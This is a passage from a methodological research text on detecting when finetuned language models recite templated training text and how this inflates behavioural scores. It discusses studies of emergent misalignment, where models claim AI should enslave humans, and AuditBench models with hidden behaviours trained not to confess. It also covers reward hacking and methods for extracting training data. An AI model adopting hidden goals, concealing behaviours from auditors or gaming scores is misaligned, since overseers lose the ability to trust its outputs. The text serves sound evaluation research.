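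Invented names are stronger evidence of recitation, because a model is unlikely to produce them otherwise. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) examined models that Slocum et al. had finetuned on false facts about baking, a drug approval and three other subjects. A fictitious expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the models' output, as a cake researcher in one case and a chemist of Roman concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had used her name in all five collections. In four of them, her name appeared in 25 to 56 per cent of the documents and in 14 to 48 per cent of the text sampled from the models finetuned on them.

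The fifth collection shows that such rates are easy to overinterpret. Only one baking document in 200 mentioned her, but she appeared in about half of the output. Brzozowski and colleagues used a decoding method that exaggerates the effects of finetuning, so she would presumably be rarer in ordinary answers. In the invented corpus, each name appears in only a few documents, and an answer that gives advice may not need a name. Finding Marta Oliveira in an answer about a food truck would therefore strongly suggest recitation, but her absence would be only weak evidence against it.

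### Output peakedness

When a model has memorised an answer, its sampled answers should cluster around the greedy one. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, turned this idea into a test for whether a model had trained on the questions in a benchmark. They generate one greedy answer and many sampled answers to the same prompt, and count the edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions of single tokens) that separate each sample from the greedy answer. The peakedness of the output is the share of samples that are close to it:

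Peak = (1/n) Σ I(ED(s_i, s_greedy) ≤ α · l).

Here n is the number of samples, ED is the number of edits, and l is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens. The indicator I equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With the default α of 0.05, a sample of 100 tokens is close if it is within five edits of the greedy answer. The test flags a prompt when peakedness exceeds 0.01, so with 50 samples, one close sample is enough.

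The threshold can be this low because two long answers rarely match by chance. Even if each chosen token has a probability of 0.95, two samples have less than a 1 per cent chance of agreeing on 100 tokens in a row.

Dong and colleagues tried the test on 2,224 cases, built by finetuning four models on programming or school mathematics problems under many settings. It was right in 71.5 per cent of the programming cases and 70.6 per cent of the mathematics cases, compared with 56.3 and 65.6 per cent for the best of the other methods. It also worked when the training data contained only reworded problems with different solutions, where the other methods did poorly. This is encouraging for templated datasets, where the wording also varies from copy to copy.

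However, the test compares whole answers, and a recited template may be only part of an answer. In the worked example on decoding, sampling at a temperature of 0.8, the usual setting for this test, would reproduce the 26-token passage in about 52 per cent of answers. If the model then generated another 70 tokens that were not recited, almost no sample would be within five edits of the greedy answer, and peakedness would be close to zero. Cutting every answer to its first 26 tokens would bring peakedness back to just over a half. Slots cause a similar problem, so the researcher should mask them before counting edits.

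Output can also be highly peaked for reasons other than recitation. A model that answers every question with "No, I wouldn't" has very peaked output but may not have recited anything. Long training can also make a model's output more peaked on every subject, as it did in Carlsson and colleagues' experiments. A researcher can check for both by measuring peakedness on unrelated questions and in the model before finetuning.

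A later test was much less favourable to the method. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, finetuned three small models from the Pythia family, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on training sets that included some benchmark problems once, five times or ten times. The comparison was with perplexity, which should be lower on problems from the training set. An accuracy of 50 per cent is what guessing would achieve. For the largest model, after three epochs on school mathematics, the results were:

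| Finetuning method | Peakedness, 1 copy | Peakedness, 10 copies | Perplexity, 1 copy | Perplexity, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 50% | 51% | 58% | 78% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 50% | 92% | 75% | 100% |
| All weights | 50% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The peakedness test detected recitation only after the model had begun to give nearly the same answer every time. The test's accuracy stayed at chance while the training loss was above about 1, and rose sharply in some runs once the loss fell below 0.5. With rank-8 LoRA and ten copies, the model had learned to lay out its working like the training examples, but its answers still differed from sample to sample. Changing the test's settings didn't help.

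Peakedness missed most of the models that had trained on the test problems, which is a serious failure for someone auditing a benchmark. But the researcher with the cautious model already knows what her model trained on, and perplexity would only confirm it. She wants to know whether the model repeats a fixed answer, so a measure that responds to repetition and ignores other learning suits her better. Low peakedness would mean that the model has not settled on one complete answer, though it could still be reciting shorter passages or alternating between templates.

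Sela's rank-8 model also reached 92 per cent accuracy after 20 epochs with ten copies, or 200 repetitions of each problem. The cautious model is trained on its fixed text 250 times. The comparison is rough, since Sela's models are tiny and the problems have no slots, but it suggests that a low rank alone won't keep the output from becoming peaked.

### Copied sentence shapes

Word matching also misses stylistic copies of a template. The reply about the violin contains the sentence "A small effort today is worth more than a larger effort that may never arrive", which replaces the template's "gain" with "effort". The sentence shares no 8-gram with the corpus, and masking the slots doesn't help because "gain" wasn't a slot.

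Shaib and colleagues find such copies by replacing words with their parts of speech. A tagging program gives each word one of 36 tags, such as determiner, adjective or singular noun. They look for sequences of four to eight tags that recur across a collection of texts, which they call syntactic templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

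In the sentence about effort, the words from "is worth" to "never arrive" have the same 11 tags as the corresponding words in the investment template. These 11 tags contain four matching sequences of eight, although the word search found no matches.

Shaib and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for memorisation. When they matched parts of speech instead of words, the share of continuations that counted as copies rose from 5.3 to 6.4 per cent. One of the additional matches was a property listing with its rents changed. Another was a film review in which "shy, redundant" became "timid, recursive" and "irritation" became "annoyance".

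With so few tags, many sequences recur by accident or because of the genre. About 95 per cent of film-review summaries written by language models contained at least one common six-tag sequence, compared with 38 per cent of the human-written texts. For summaries of medical evidence, which follow a strict format, the figure was 83 per cent even for human-written texts. Three-quarters of the sequences in OLMo's output were also common in its pretraining data. A raw count of shared tag sequences would therefore be nearly useless for the cautious model. The researcher should count only sequences that are frequent in the corpus and rare in the starting model's answers. Longer sequences will also give fewer accidental matches.

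Embeddings allow still looser matching. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The maths problem with changed options scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity by this method. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching characters had understated memorisation in OLMo 2 by at least a factor of ten.

Embedding similarity suits the question of whether somebody could recover the useful content of a training set, because texts with the same meaning should then count as matches. In the cautious-adviser study, though, even an original piece of cautious advice about a gamble means much the same as the templates. An embedding score would count it as recitation and hide the generalisation that the researcher hopes to find. She can use embeddings to choose which answers to read by hand, but not to classify them.

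### When the corpus is unavailable

Someone who examines another group's model may not have its training documents. In that case, the model itself can sometimes supply them.

Barbero and colleagues used the chat template, the fixed markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Models generally learn these markers only after pretraining, so the markers are strongly associated with the later training data. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a conversation and a user's turn, and sampled at temperature 1. The model wrote a question and then answered it. The researchers generated a million such texts and compared them with the 939,000 examples in the model's first finetuning set.

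The average similarity between a generated text and its closest training example was 0.892 with the full opening and 0.857 with only the marker that begins any text. The full opening raised similarity only modestly, but some outputs nearly duplicated training examples. A second model, trained to solve problems with reinforcement learning (rewards for correct answers), reproduced at least one of its training questions word for word.

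The method needs control over the chat markers, which users of commercial models normally lack. The markers may also be the wrong cue for a templated corpus. The 300 documents in the example are plain text without chat markers, so an empty prompt with no markers would be closer to the training format. An examiner who doesn't know how the model was finetuned should try prompts with and without markers.

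Brzozowski and colleagues leave the chat markers out and start from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In". At each step, they compare the finetuned model's probabilities with the starting model's and favour the tokens that finetuning has made more probable. The new score of a token x is

log p′(x) = (1 + β) log p_finetuned(x) − β log p_starting(x) + constant,

with β normally set to 1, so that each token is weighted by its finetuned probability squared and divided by its starting probability. Suppose that finetuning has raised one token from 0.01 to 0.30 and left another at 0.40. The first gets a weight of 0.30² / 0.01 = 9 and the second a weight of 0.4. Ordinary sampling would choose the second token more often, but the adjusted method chooses the first about 96 per cent of the time if these are the only two candidates.

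The formula could also give nonsense tokens a high weight. A token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand would get a weight of 1, more than the token at 0.40. To prevent this, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the finetuned model's most probable token.

The researchers applied it to 20 finetuned models, covering the five false facts and four starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each finetuned model, one language model described the training content based on 50 generated texts, and another graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific details, such as a drug's name or an exact number. Sixteen of the 20 descriptions averaged 4 or more. The comparison with the starting model raised the average grade most for the largest model, from 1.82 to 3.49. The smallest Gemma model already averaged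 3.71 with ordinary sampling, and the comparison raised that to 4.31.

The method needs the token probabilities of both models. Its output shows what finetuning made more probable, which is different from what the model writes when asked for advice. A reasonable way to combine the method with the overlap procedure is to collect the passages that recur in the recovered text, remove those that the starting model also produces, and search ordinary answers for the rest, using them as a substitute corpus. No published study seems to have tried this on a templated corpus.

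### Where the search goes wrong

Common phrases cause false positives. If a template includes "never invest more than you can afford to lose", a model can produce the same eight or nine words without having seen the template. Slack and Al Moubayed chose prompts of at least 12 tokens for their memorisation tests because shorter ones often occur in unrelated collections of text. Comparing the finetuned model with the starting model shows how many such matches to expect, but not which answers are false positives. The researcher could remove the most common sayings from her templates before training.

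The opposite error occurs when a model reproduces a text that no n-gram search can find in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the sequences.

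Every surviving sequence that the researchers looked up still had near-duplicates in the data, differing by a few tokens. When they also deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, only about 1 per cent of the sequences survived, and these were mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no sign that the models had composed the texts independently.

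A second experiment in the same work is closer to a templated corpus. Liu and colleagues took texts of about 250 tokens and made as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. The copies had random tokens in different positions, chosen so that no copy shared a run of a given length with the original. After finetuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete an original text word for word when half of the tokens in every copy were random.

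Filled slots alter the text less, and always in the same places, so the fixed text of the invented corpus remains easy to find. Recitation is harder to detect if someone adds variety by swapping synonyms at random in every copy. The model might then learn the common version behind the copies and recite a passage that appears in none of them. Searching for near matches, such as passages that differ from the answer by at most one word in five, would catch many of these cases.

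Finetuning can also make a model recite text it memorised in pretraining. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, models finetuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami reproduced long passages from books by more than 30 other writers, in some cases over 80 per cent of a book. An answer about money could similarly be a memorised passage from an old newspaper column. It would share nothing with the templates, and the starting model might never have given it in reply to the same question, so the researcher could mistake it for something the model learned in finetuning.

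This risk seems smaller for templated corpora. Finetuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are widely available online, made the model reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as finetuning on Murakami did, but finetuning on machine-written stories made it reproduce almost none. The researchers conclude that the finetuning text has to overlap with the pretraining data to have this effect. However, they tested this on only one book, and a template that borrows from real financial advice could still make a model reproduce some memorised text.

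Paraphrased recitation is the hardest kind to detect. "Better a sure profit than a bigger one that might never come" shares no run of words or sentence structure with the investment template. The model may have rephrased a stored sentence or reached the advice from a general preference for safety, and comparing the answer with the template can't show which. The person reading the fifty answers can still note which ones below the overlap threshold follow a template's reasoning point by point. If six out of 25 do, the recitation rate from the overlap procedure is a lower bound, and the researcher should report it as one.

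## How recitation distorts the behavioural score

Once the researcher has marked each answer as recited or not, she can calculate how much of the caution score comes from recitation. Let r be the share of answers that are recitations, a the share of recitations that the grader scores as cautious, and b the share of all other answers that the grader scores as cautious. The overall score is

S = r · a + (1 − r) · b.

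Suppose that she samples five answers to each of the forty money questions, 200 in all, and gets these counts:

| | Answers | Scored as cautious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned model, recited | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Finetuned model, not recited | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Finetuned model, all | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Starting model | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Finetuning seems to have raised caution by 50 points, from 20 to 70 per cent. Among the answers that aren't recitations, caution rose only 5 points, from 20 to 25 per cent. Recitations make up 60 per cent of the answers and are all cautious, so they contribute 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 48 of the 50 points. The other answers contribute 0.4 × (25 − 20) = 2.

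Even the 5-point rise is doubtful. With 80 answers in one group and 200 in the other, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 16 points, even assuming all the answers are independent. The overlap search also misses paraphrases. If four of the 20 cautious answers are reworded templates, 16 of 76 remain, or 21 per cent, and the rise shrinks to about 1 point.

### Why deleting the recited answers doesn't correct the score

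If she deletes the 120 recitations, the remaining 80 answers are a selected group, because the model's own output determined which ones stayed. Their 25 per cent rate of caution may therefore differ from the model's true rate.

Some of the selection may be between questions. Suppose the model always recites on 24 of the questions and never on the other 16. The 25 per cent then covers only those 16, while the starting model's 20 per cent covers all 40. Finetuning raised caution on the 16 questions by 15 points if the starting model scored 10 per cent on them, but lowered it by 15 points if the starting model scored 40 per cent. Comparing the two models on the same 16 questions solves this problem, but doesn't show how finetuning affected caution on the other 24.

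In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) build such a comparison into a benchmark for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task. They sort 3,202 test items into 15 subject areas and leave out those that share a subject with the finetuning data. This rule depends on the item, not the answer, so the starting and finetuned models are given the same items. However, they also discard incoherent answers, and that filter depends on the model's output. Finetuning lowered Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers by an average of 26.5 percentage points, and they warn that a large drop can leave a skewed subset.

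Selection within a question is harder to deal with. If three of five answers to the food-truck question are recitations, comparing the models on that question doesn't help, because an answer's opening words may determine both whether it is cautious and whether it is a recitation. An answer that begins "The right decision was" continues into the template, while one that begins "Sounds fun" is probably neither cautious nor a recitation. Deleting recitations would then mainly remove answers in which the model leaned towards caution anyway.

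In the extreme case, a model might really be cautious in 70 per cent of its answers and usually express that caution in the templates' words. It could then produce the same counts as in the table, with 120 recitations, 20 cautious answers in its own words and 60 incautious ones.

What she can't observe is how the model would have answered in those 120 cases without the template. If none of the replacement answers were cautious, its rate would be 20 out of 200, or 10 per cent. If all of them were, it would be 140 out of 200, or 70 per cent. In general, the rate lies between

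(1 − r) · b and (1 − r) · b + r.

The starting model scored 20 per cent, so finetuning could have lowered caution by as much as 10 points or raised it by as much as 50. The gap between the two bounds always equals r, the share of answers that are recited, so a model that recited in 5 per cent of its answers would have a range of only 5 points.

Narrowing the range requires new data, which she could get by generating the 120 answers again with Carlsson and colleagues' citation blocker switched on. If 36 of the new answers were cautious, the estimate would be (20 + 36) / 200, or 28 per cent. This assumes that the blocker changes only the wording. Nobody seems to have tested this on a templated corpus, and the model could still paraphrase memorised answers.

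Researchers also need to state which denominator they used, since the same 20 answers are 25 per cent of the unrecited answers and 10 per cent of the total. Domingues and colleagues face a similar choice with refusals. They keep refusals in the denominator for dangerous requests, because refusing is the right response, but remove them for factual errors, because a refusal contains nothing to compare with the correct answer. Recitation is closer to the second case, since a recited answer doesn't show the model's tendency.

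### Why 120 recited answers are not 120 observations

A grader's verdict on a recited answer depends almost entirely on which passage the model recited. If each of the six templates accounts for 20 of the 120 recitations, the 120 verdicts cover only six passages, each repeated 20 times. If the grader had considered one of those passages ordinary common sense instead of caution, the total score would have dropped from 70 to 60 per cent.

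If 120 independent answers were all cautious, she could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was at least 97.5 per cent. Six out of six supports a lower limit of only 61 per cent. Even counting six overstates the evidence, because she wrote all six passages to recommend caution, so the grader's verdicts mostly confirm that she wrote them well.

A standard formula gives the effective number of independent answers when n answers come in groups of m:

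n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. For the recitations, m is 20 and ρ is 1, which gives six. Answers to the same question are related too, even when none is a recitation. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers are worth about 67.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) therefore uses the question as the unit of analysis. In one experiment, 27.7 per cent of 2,100 answers were misaligned, with a 95 per cent interval of 21.3 to 34.6 per cent. Treating the answers as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 26 to 30 per cent. Roughly 175 independent answers would give an interval as wide as the one reported.

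To calculate such an interval, the researcher can draw forty questions at random from her original forty, allowing repeats, keep all five answers to each, and recalculate the score. After a thousand draws, the middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval. This accounts for the grouping by question but not by template, because the same passage appears in answers to many questions. She should therefore also report how much the score changes when she reverses the verdict on each template in turn.

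Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. Domingues and colleagues resample their test items in a similar way and note that their intervals omit this variation because they have only one run per configuration. All 200 answers in the example also come from one model.

### How graders credit recited text

The simplest grader is a list of keywords. Someone who has just written six templates about caution will probably choose words from them, such as "safe", "certain" and "savings account". Every recitation then counts as cautious, while a cautious answer in other words, such as "I'd keep the cash where it is", does not. This overstates the caution in recited answers and understates it in the rest, which widens the measured gap between the two groups.

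The score also credits answers that give the wrong advice, such as telling a user to "leave it well alone" when their savings are already in a racehorse.

An LLM judge can recognise caution in any wording, but it normally grades one answer at a time without seeing the corpus, so it cannot detect that twenty answers are copies of one passage. Many studies also discard answers that a judge rates low on coherence. This removes garbled text but keeps recited templates, because they are fluent.

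Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, ran into this problem with models trained to write code with security holes. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, such a model might list harmless plans and include a command that deletes every file on a computer. Their usual scoring would count this answer as coherent and misaligned, but they wanted to exclude it because it resembled the training data. They raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 out of 100 and confirmed by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something worse than insecure code. They admit that the line is blurry, as with one answer consisting of code that would display the message "join my cult", which is both insecure and a sign of broader misbehaviour.

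Thresholds add another source of error. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different values on a 100-point scale, which makes scores on the threshold likely. When answers are recited, every copy of a passage may get the same threshold score, so a small change in the rule could reclassify 20 answers at once.

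A control model doesn't remove recitation from the comparison either. Domingues and colleagues pair most of their finetuned models with a control trained on the same prompts but with harmless responses, which is a good way to separate the effect of the responses from that of the prompts. If the researcher trained a control on six templates that recommend the gamble, the control would probably recite them. Its caution score would fall, and the difference between the two models would grow beyond 50 points even though neither had acquired a disposition.

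### Rescoring emergent misalignment

In research on emergent misalignment, separating kinds of answer changed the result. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The finetuned model gave misaligned answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance, the finetuned model's rate was 6 per cent.

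*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) describes a class project at Georgia Tech that applied the same method to ordinary data. The students finetuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on datasets such as medical questions, customer support, financial advice and fiction. They asked each model the 48 questions 15 times and had GPT-4o grade each model's 720 answers. Under the usual grading, several of the models counted as emergently misaligned.

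When the students read the answers, many didn't seem to fit the questions. Someone with borrowed scuba equipment and no training asked whether it was safe to try it in the sea, and the fiction-trained model replied with a long, rambling monologue. Models trained to write database queries answered personal questions with queries. The judge had understandably marked such answers as misaligned, but they mostly reproduced the training format in reply to unrelated questions.

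Hao and Andrews distinguish three levels of generalisation, using a model trained on risky financial advice as an example:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in the training context | Risky financial advice in reply to a financial question |
| Training content where an open question allows it | Risky financial advice in reply to "What is your wish?" |
| A general change in character | Hostility to humans on all sorts of subjects |

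They count only a general change in character as emergent misalignment. To measure it, they gave the judge a description of the finetuning data and of the three levels, and told it to look only for the last. All the measured rates fell. For example, the judge no longer counted poor medical advice from the finance-trained model. Only the finance and fiction models still showed a trace of emergent misalignment, on some types of question.

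The project is small, and the lower rates aren't necessarily the correct ones. The students confirmed by reading samples that the new instructions removed the unwanted answers "aggressively", but they don't report how many genuine cases the judge also removed. They also combined several decisions in one score, while *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) keeps them separate. It counts an answer as emergent misalignment if the alignment score is below 30, the coherence score is above 50, and a separate classifier finds that the answer doesn't relate to the finetuning subject. With separate labels, a reader can recalculate the rate under another definition.

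For the cautious model, the judge also needs to label subject and wording separately, because a response can be on the training subject without being recitation, as with an original warning about a friend's restaurant. If the judge excluded everything about money, it would discard caution that the model had actually learned.

Jan Betley, replying to Hao and Andrews, said that he had revised the original judge's instructions many times and checked the results by hand. The judge could already label an answer as code when a model produced Python for no reason. He also distinguished between showing that emergent misalignment exists and measuring how strong it is. Researchers can show that it exists by finding clear cases among the answers, and reporting 15 per cent instead of 5 matters less. But before claiming that one model is more misaligned than another, they have to make sure that the difference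 doesn't come from training content appearing where it doesn't belong.

The warning about comparisons applies to templated corpora. Suppose a second cautious model, trained on twelve templates instead of six, recites in only 20 per cent of its answers. If 25 per cent of its other answers are cautious, as before, its total score is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the six-template model. A researcher who compared the totals would conclude that fewer templates teach more caution, although the two models differ only in how often they recite.

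Betley's advice on detection is harder to apply here. It works for emergent misalignment because the original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to those questions, so a few clear cases are enough. The starting model in the example is already cautious 20 per cent of the time, so a few cautious answers in original wording don't show that finetuning had an effect. Even detecting an effect requires comparing rates.

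### Leaked training text in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of model organisms that shows how far training text can spread. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, for researchers to practise finding. The team trained half of the models on chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents per behaviour. These documents described tests of PRISM-4, a fictional AI system made by a fictional company called Nexus Research. To measure a behaviour, the team ran 50 scenarios and had a language model rate each response from 0 to 10. All the models displayed their behaviour more than the starting model did.

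Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports a test of document-trained versions of these models, based on Qwen 3 14B, without the usual instruction telling the model that it is PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2 per cent named PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41 per cent had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also presented the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact.

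For example, when the group asked the flattery model "What inspired the author to write this book?", it replied that the author had been inspired by PRISM-4 and its habit of offering personal praise. If the sample is representative, about 6 per cent of all completions mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus for no reason, and about 3 per cent restated the hidden behaviour as well.

The figures for what Arcadia Alignment calls verbatim leakage are counts of names, not copied passages. A completion can mention PRISM-4 in a sentence that appears in no training document. Some of the leaks may therefore be facts that the model mentions too readily, like Slocum and colleagues' Relyvrio. To show how many are recitations, we would need to search the completions for text that overlaps with the training documents.

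The flattery example also shows that recitation can lower a behavioural score. A statement that PRISM-4 praises its users describes flattery but doesn't flatter anyone, so a careful judge would give it no credit. If 15 per cent of a model's answers were such statements and it flattered the user in 70 per cent of the others, its score would be about 60 per cent. In the investment template, the recited text is itself cautious advice, so recitation raises the score instead.

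A developer of AuditBench replied that the team had trained its models without reasoning, using a new Qwen chat format that omitted the reasoning markers, and that this probably explained the degradation. Arcadia Alignment had also found that one model used its reasoning section correctly only 56 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent before finetuning. The training format convincingly explains that failure, but it is less clear why it would make a model talk about PRISM-4. The developer added that all the core results came from the Llama versions, which limits what the Qwen figures imply about the benchmark.

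Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong. In his view, the trained behaviours were too salient for a test of auditing methods, where the behaviour is supposed to be hidden, but this was not a problem for studies of extreme character training or emergent misalignment.

Sheshadri and colleagues' results give some support to the concern about auditing. They gave an AI investigator various tools and counted how often it identified the hidden behaviour. On document-trained models with one kind of training against confessing, the investigator succeeded about 40 per cent of the time using chat alone, and 86.6 per cent of the time with a tool that had the model continue many pieces of plain text. The same tool helped much less with models trained on transcripts. This may be because the document-trained models leaked their training documents, and a model that had acquired a hidden behaviour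 in some other way might not leak anything.

The behavioural score alone wouldn't distinguish a leaky model from a better one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that organisms with similar rates of the target behaviour can differ greatly in how well they hold an ordinary conversation, and recommends judging them on several objectives.

### What recitation does and doesn't refute

A model that really prefers safe options may express that preference in the templates' words, so a high recitation rate doesn't prove that the disposition is absent. The 70 per cent bound describes such a model.

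Recitation makes the score weaker evidence of a disposition. A recited answer supports the claim that a model has the disposition only if a model with it would recite more often than a model without it. After 250 repetitions of each fixed sentence, both models might recite on most money questions. Even if the chance of reciting were 70 per cent with the disposition and 50 per cent without it, one recitation would multiply the odds in favour of a disposition by only 1.4. The next 119 recitations would add far less than 119 independent answers would, because they are copies of the same six passages.

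The pattern of recitation could still be informative. If the model recites when a user describes a gamble but not when the same user describes a safe purchase in similar words, it has at least learned to tell the two apart. It may be relying on a few surface cues, so the result would be a reason to investigate further.

An answer that depends on a resemblance to the training data can still reflect a learned disposition. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Some of the misbehaviour was worse than anything in the recipes, so repetition can't account for it.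 A model might similarly be cautious only about money, which would still be a disposition, though a narrower one than "risk-averse" suggests.

Whether recitation should count against a result therefore depends on the claim being made. Gupta and colleagues argue that a claim about behaviour needs different evidence from a claim about its cause. "The model gives cautious answers to these questions" is a claim about behaviour, and the full 70 per cent supports it. A user who asks about the food truck still gets a warning, even if the model is reciting it. Someone deciding whether to release the model shouldn't subtract that answer from the score merely because it came from a template.

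The grader still has to check, though, that the advice fits the user's situation.

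## Testing for a disposition beyond the training text

A model that only recites and a model that has become cautious would answer most of the forty money questions alike. The researcher can tell them apart by using tasks that are less like the six templates, because memorised sentences are less useful there.

### Five tests at growing distances

| Test | Example | If the model only recites | If the model is cautious |
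|---|---|---|---|
| New slot values | "Should I put 7,000 euros into my neighbour's vineyard?" | Cautious answer | Cautious answer |
| New wording | "My neighbour is planting vines and wants 7,000 from me. If they die, it's gone." | Less caution, unless the subject alone triggers the template | As much caution as before |
| New format or language | The same question in Portuguese, or as a form to fill in | The starting model's answer, or the template in English | As much caution as before |
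| Acting on the trait | Writing the default settings for a pension fund's software | The starting model's settings | Safer settings |
| Indirect consequences | "How many months' wages should a family keep in reserve?" | The starting model's number | A larger number |

Questions that only change the slot values give no evidence either way, since both models would warn against the vineyard. A few are still worth keeping to check that training had any effect.

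For the wording test, the researcher can borrow a design from Shaib and colleagues, whose finetuning tied each subject to one sentence pattern. They tested the models with synonyms, antonyms, random words of the same part of speech, and paraphrases with a new structure. In their illustration, "Where is Paris located?" becomes "Where is Paris undefined?" with an antonym and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with random words. A model that understands the prompt has no reason to answer "France" to either of those. The chat versions of OLMo-2 gave the expected answer this often:

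| Model size | Training wording | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase | Another subject's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 24% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 40% |

The abstract summarises the effect as a mean of 0.51, which could be either the accuracy that remained or the accuracy lost. The detailed results give similar figures for both. With another subject's pattern and grammatical prompts, accuracy fell by between 0.37 and 0.54, to between 0.40 and 0.56.

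Larger models handled paraphrases much better than smaller ones, but did no better on questions that borrowed a training pattern, so a paraphrase test alone would have missed this failure in the largest model. A test of the cautious model therefore also needs questions that use the template's wording but for which the model's cautious advice would be absurd, such as "Should I put 200 grams of sugar into my grandmother's cake?" If the model recommends leaving the cake alone, the wording triggered the answer.

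Success in a new language is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wu and colleagues' models could use rote-learned pairs of names in languages they had not trained on. Failure in a new format is also ambiguous, because a disposition may appear only in contexts that resemble the training text. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a behaviour trained under one assigned role spread further when the model had first learned to write in its usual way under that role. With this earlier training, the measure of how narrowly models confined their reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell from 34.6 to 2.0 points for a role called Competitor. The six moral tales are unlike an assistant's usual writing, so the model could have learned a real preference that appears only in stories. Asking it to finish a story about a surgeon choosing between two operations would help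 to check this.

In the next test, the model has to act on its caution without stating it. The researcher can offer it a choice between A, a certain payment, and B, a 50 per cent chance of 100 euros, and vary the payment. The gamble is worth 50 euros on average, so someone indifferent to risk would start to prefer the payment at about 50 euros, and a cautious person at perhaps 35. If the starting model switches at 48 and the finetuned model at 35, the finetuned model has become more averse to risk, and reciting a memorised sentence would not easily explain its one-letter answers. A switch at 1 euro would suggest that the model is applying the template's "however large the prize" as a rule, which is still generalisation, but of something cruder than ordinary caution.

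A model can state a belief when asked but fail to act on it. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), synthetic documents reliably implanted a belief that showed up in direct answers but often not in later tasks. Testers can also mistake lost capability for a disposition. Google DeepMind found that training on conversations without tool calls sometimes made Gemini 3 Flash worse at using tools. A model that can't call a tool may invent a reason for not calling it, which a grader can mistake for a principled refusal. Similarly, if the cautious model writes pension software that doesn't run, its prudent defaults are weak evidence of a disposition.

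Indirect consequences lie furthest from the templates, but they are hard to interpret. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn implications by associating concepts, whether the link between them is causal or accidental. In the investment template, people who decline the gamble sleep better, so the finetuned model might predict that savers sleep well without being any more cautious itself. A consequence that the templates don't mention, such as a larger recommended reserve, would be better evidence, particularly if the model doesn't also give larger numbers for everything else.

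### How Slocum and colleagues tested belief

Slocum and colleagues developed a much fuller set of tests for false facts. They implanted 24 facts, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared prompting, direct editing and SDF. For prompting, they put the fact in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts written by Claude. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights associated with one-sentence facts.

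The practical tasks included the oven program. The causal questions never mentioned the fact itself, and one asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. Fermi estimates are rough calculations of an unknown quantity, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, the researchers either told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

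| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Usually acts on the fact | Seldom does | Usually acts on the fact |
| Causal questions and Fermi estimates | Answers reflect the fact | Mostly don't | Answers reflect the fact |
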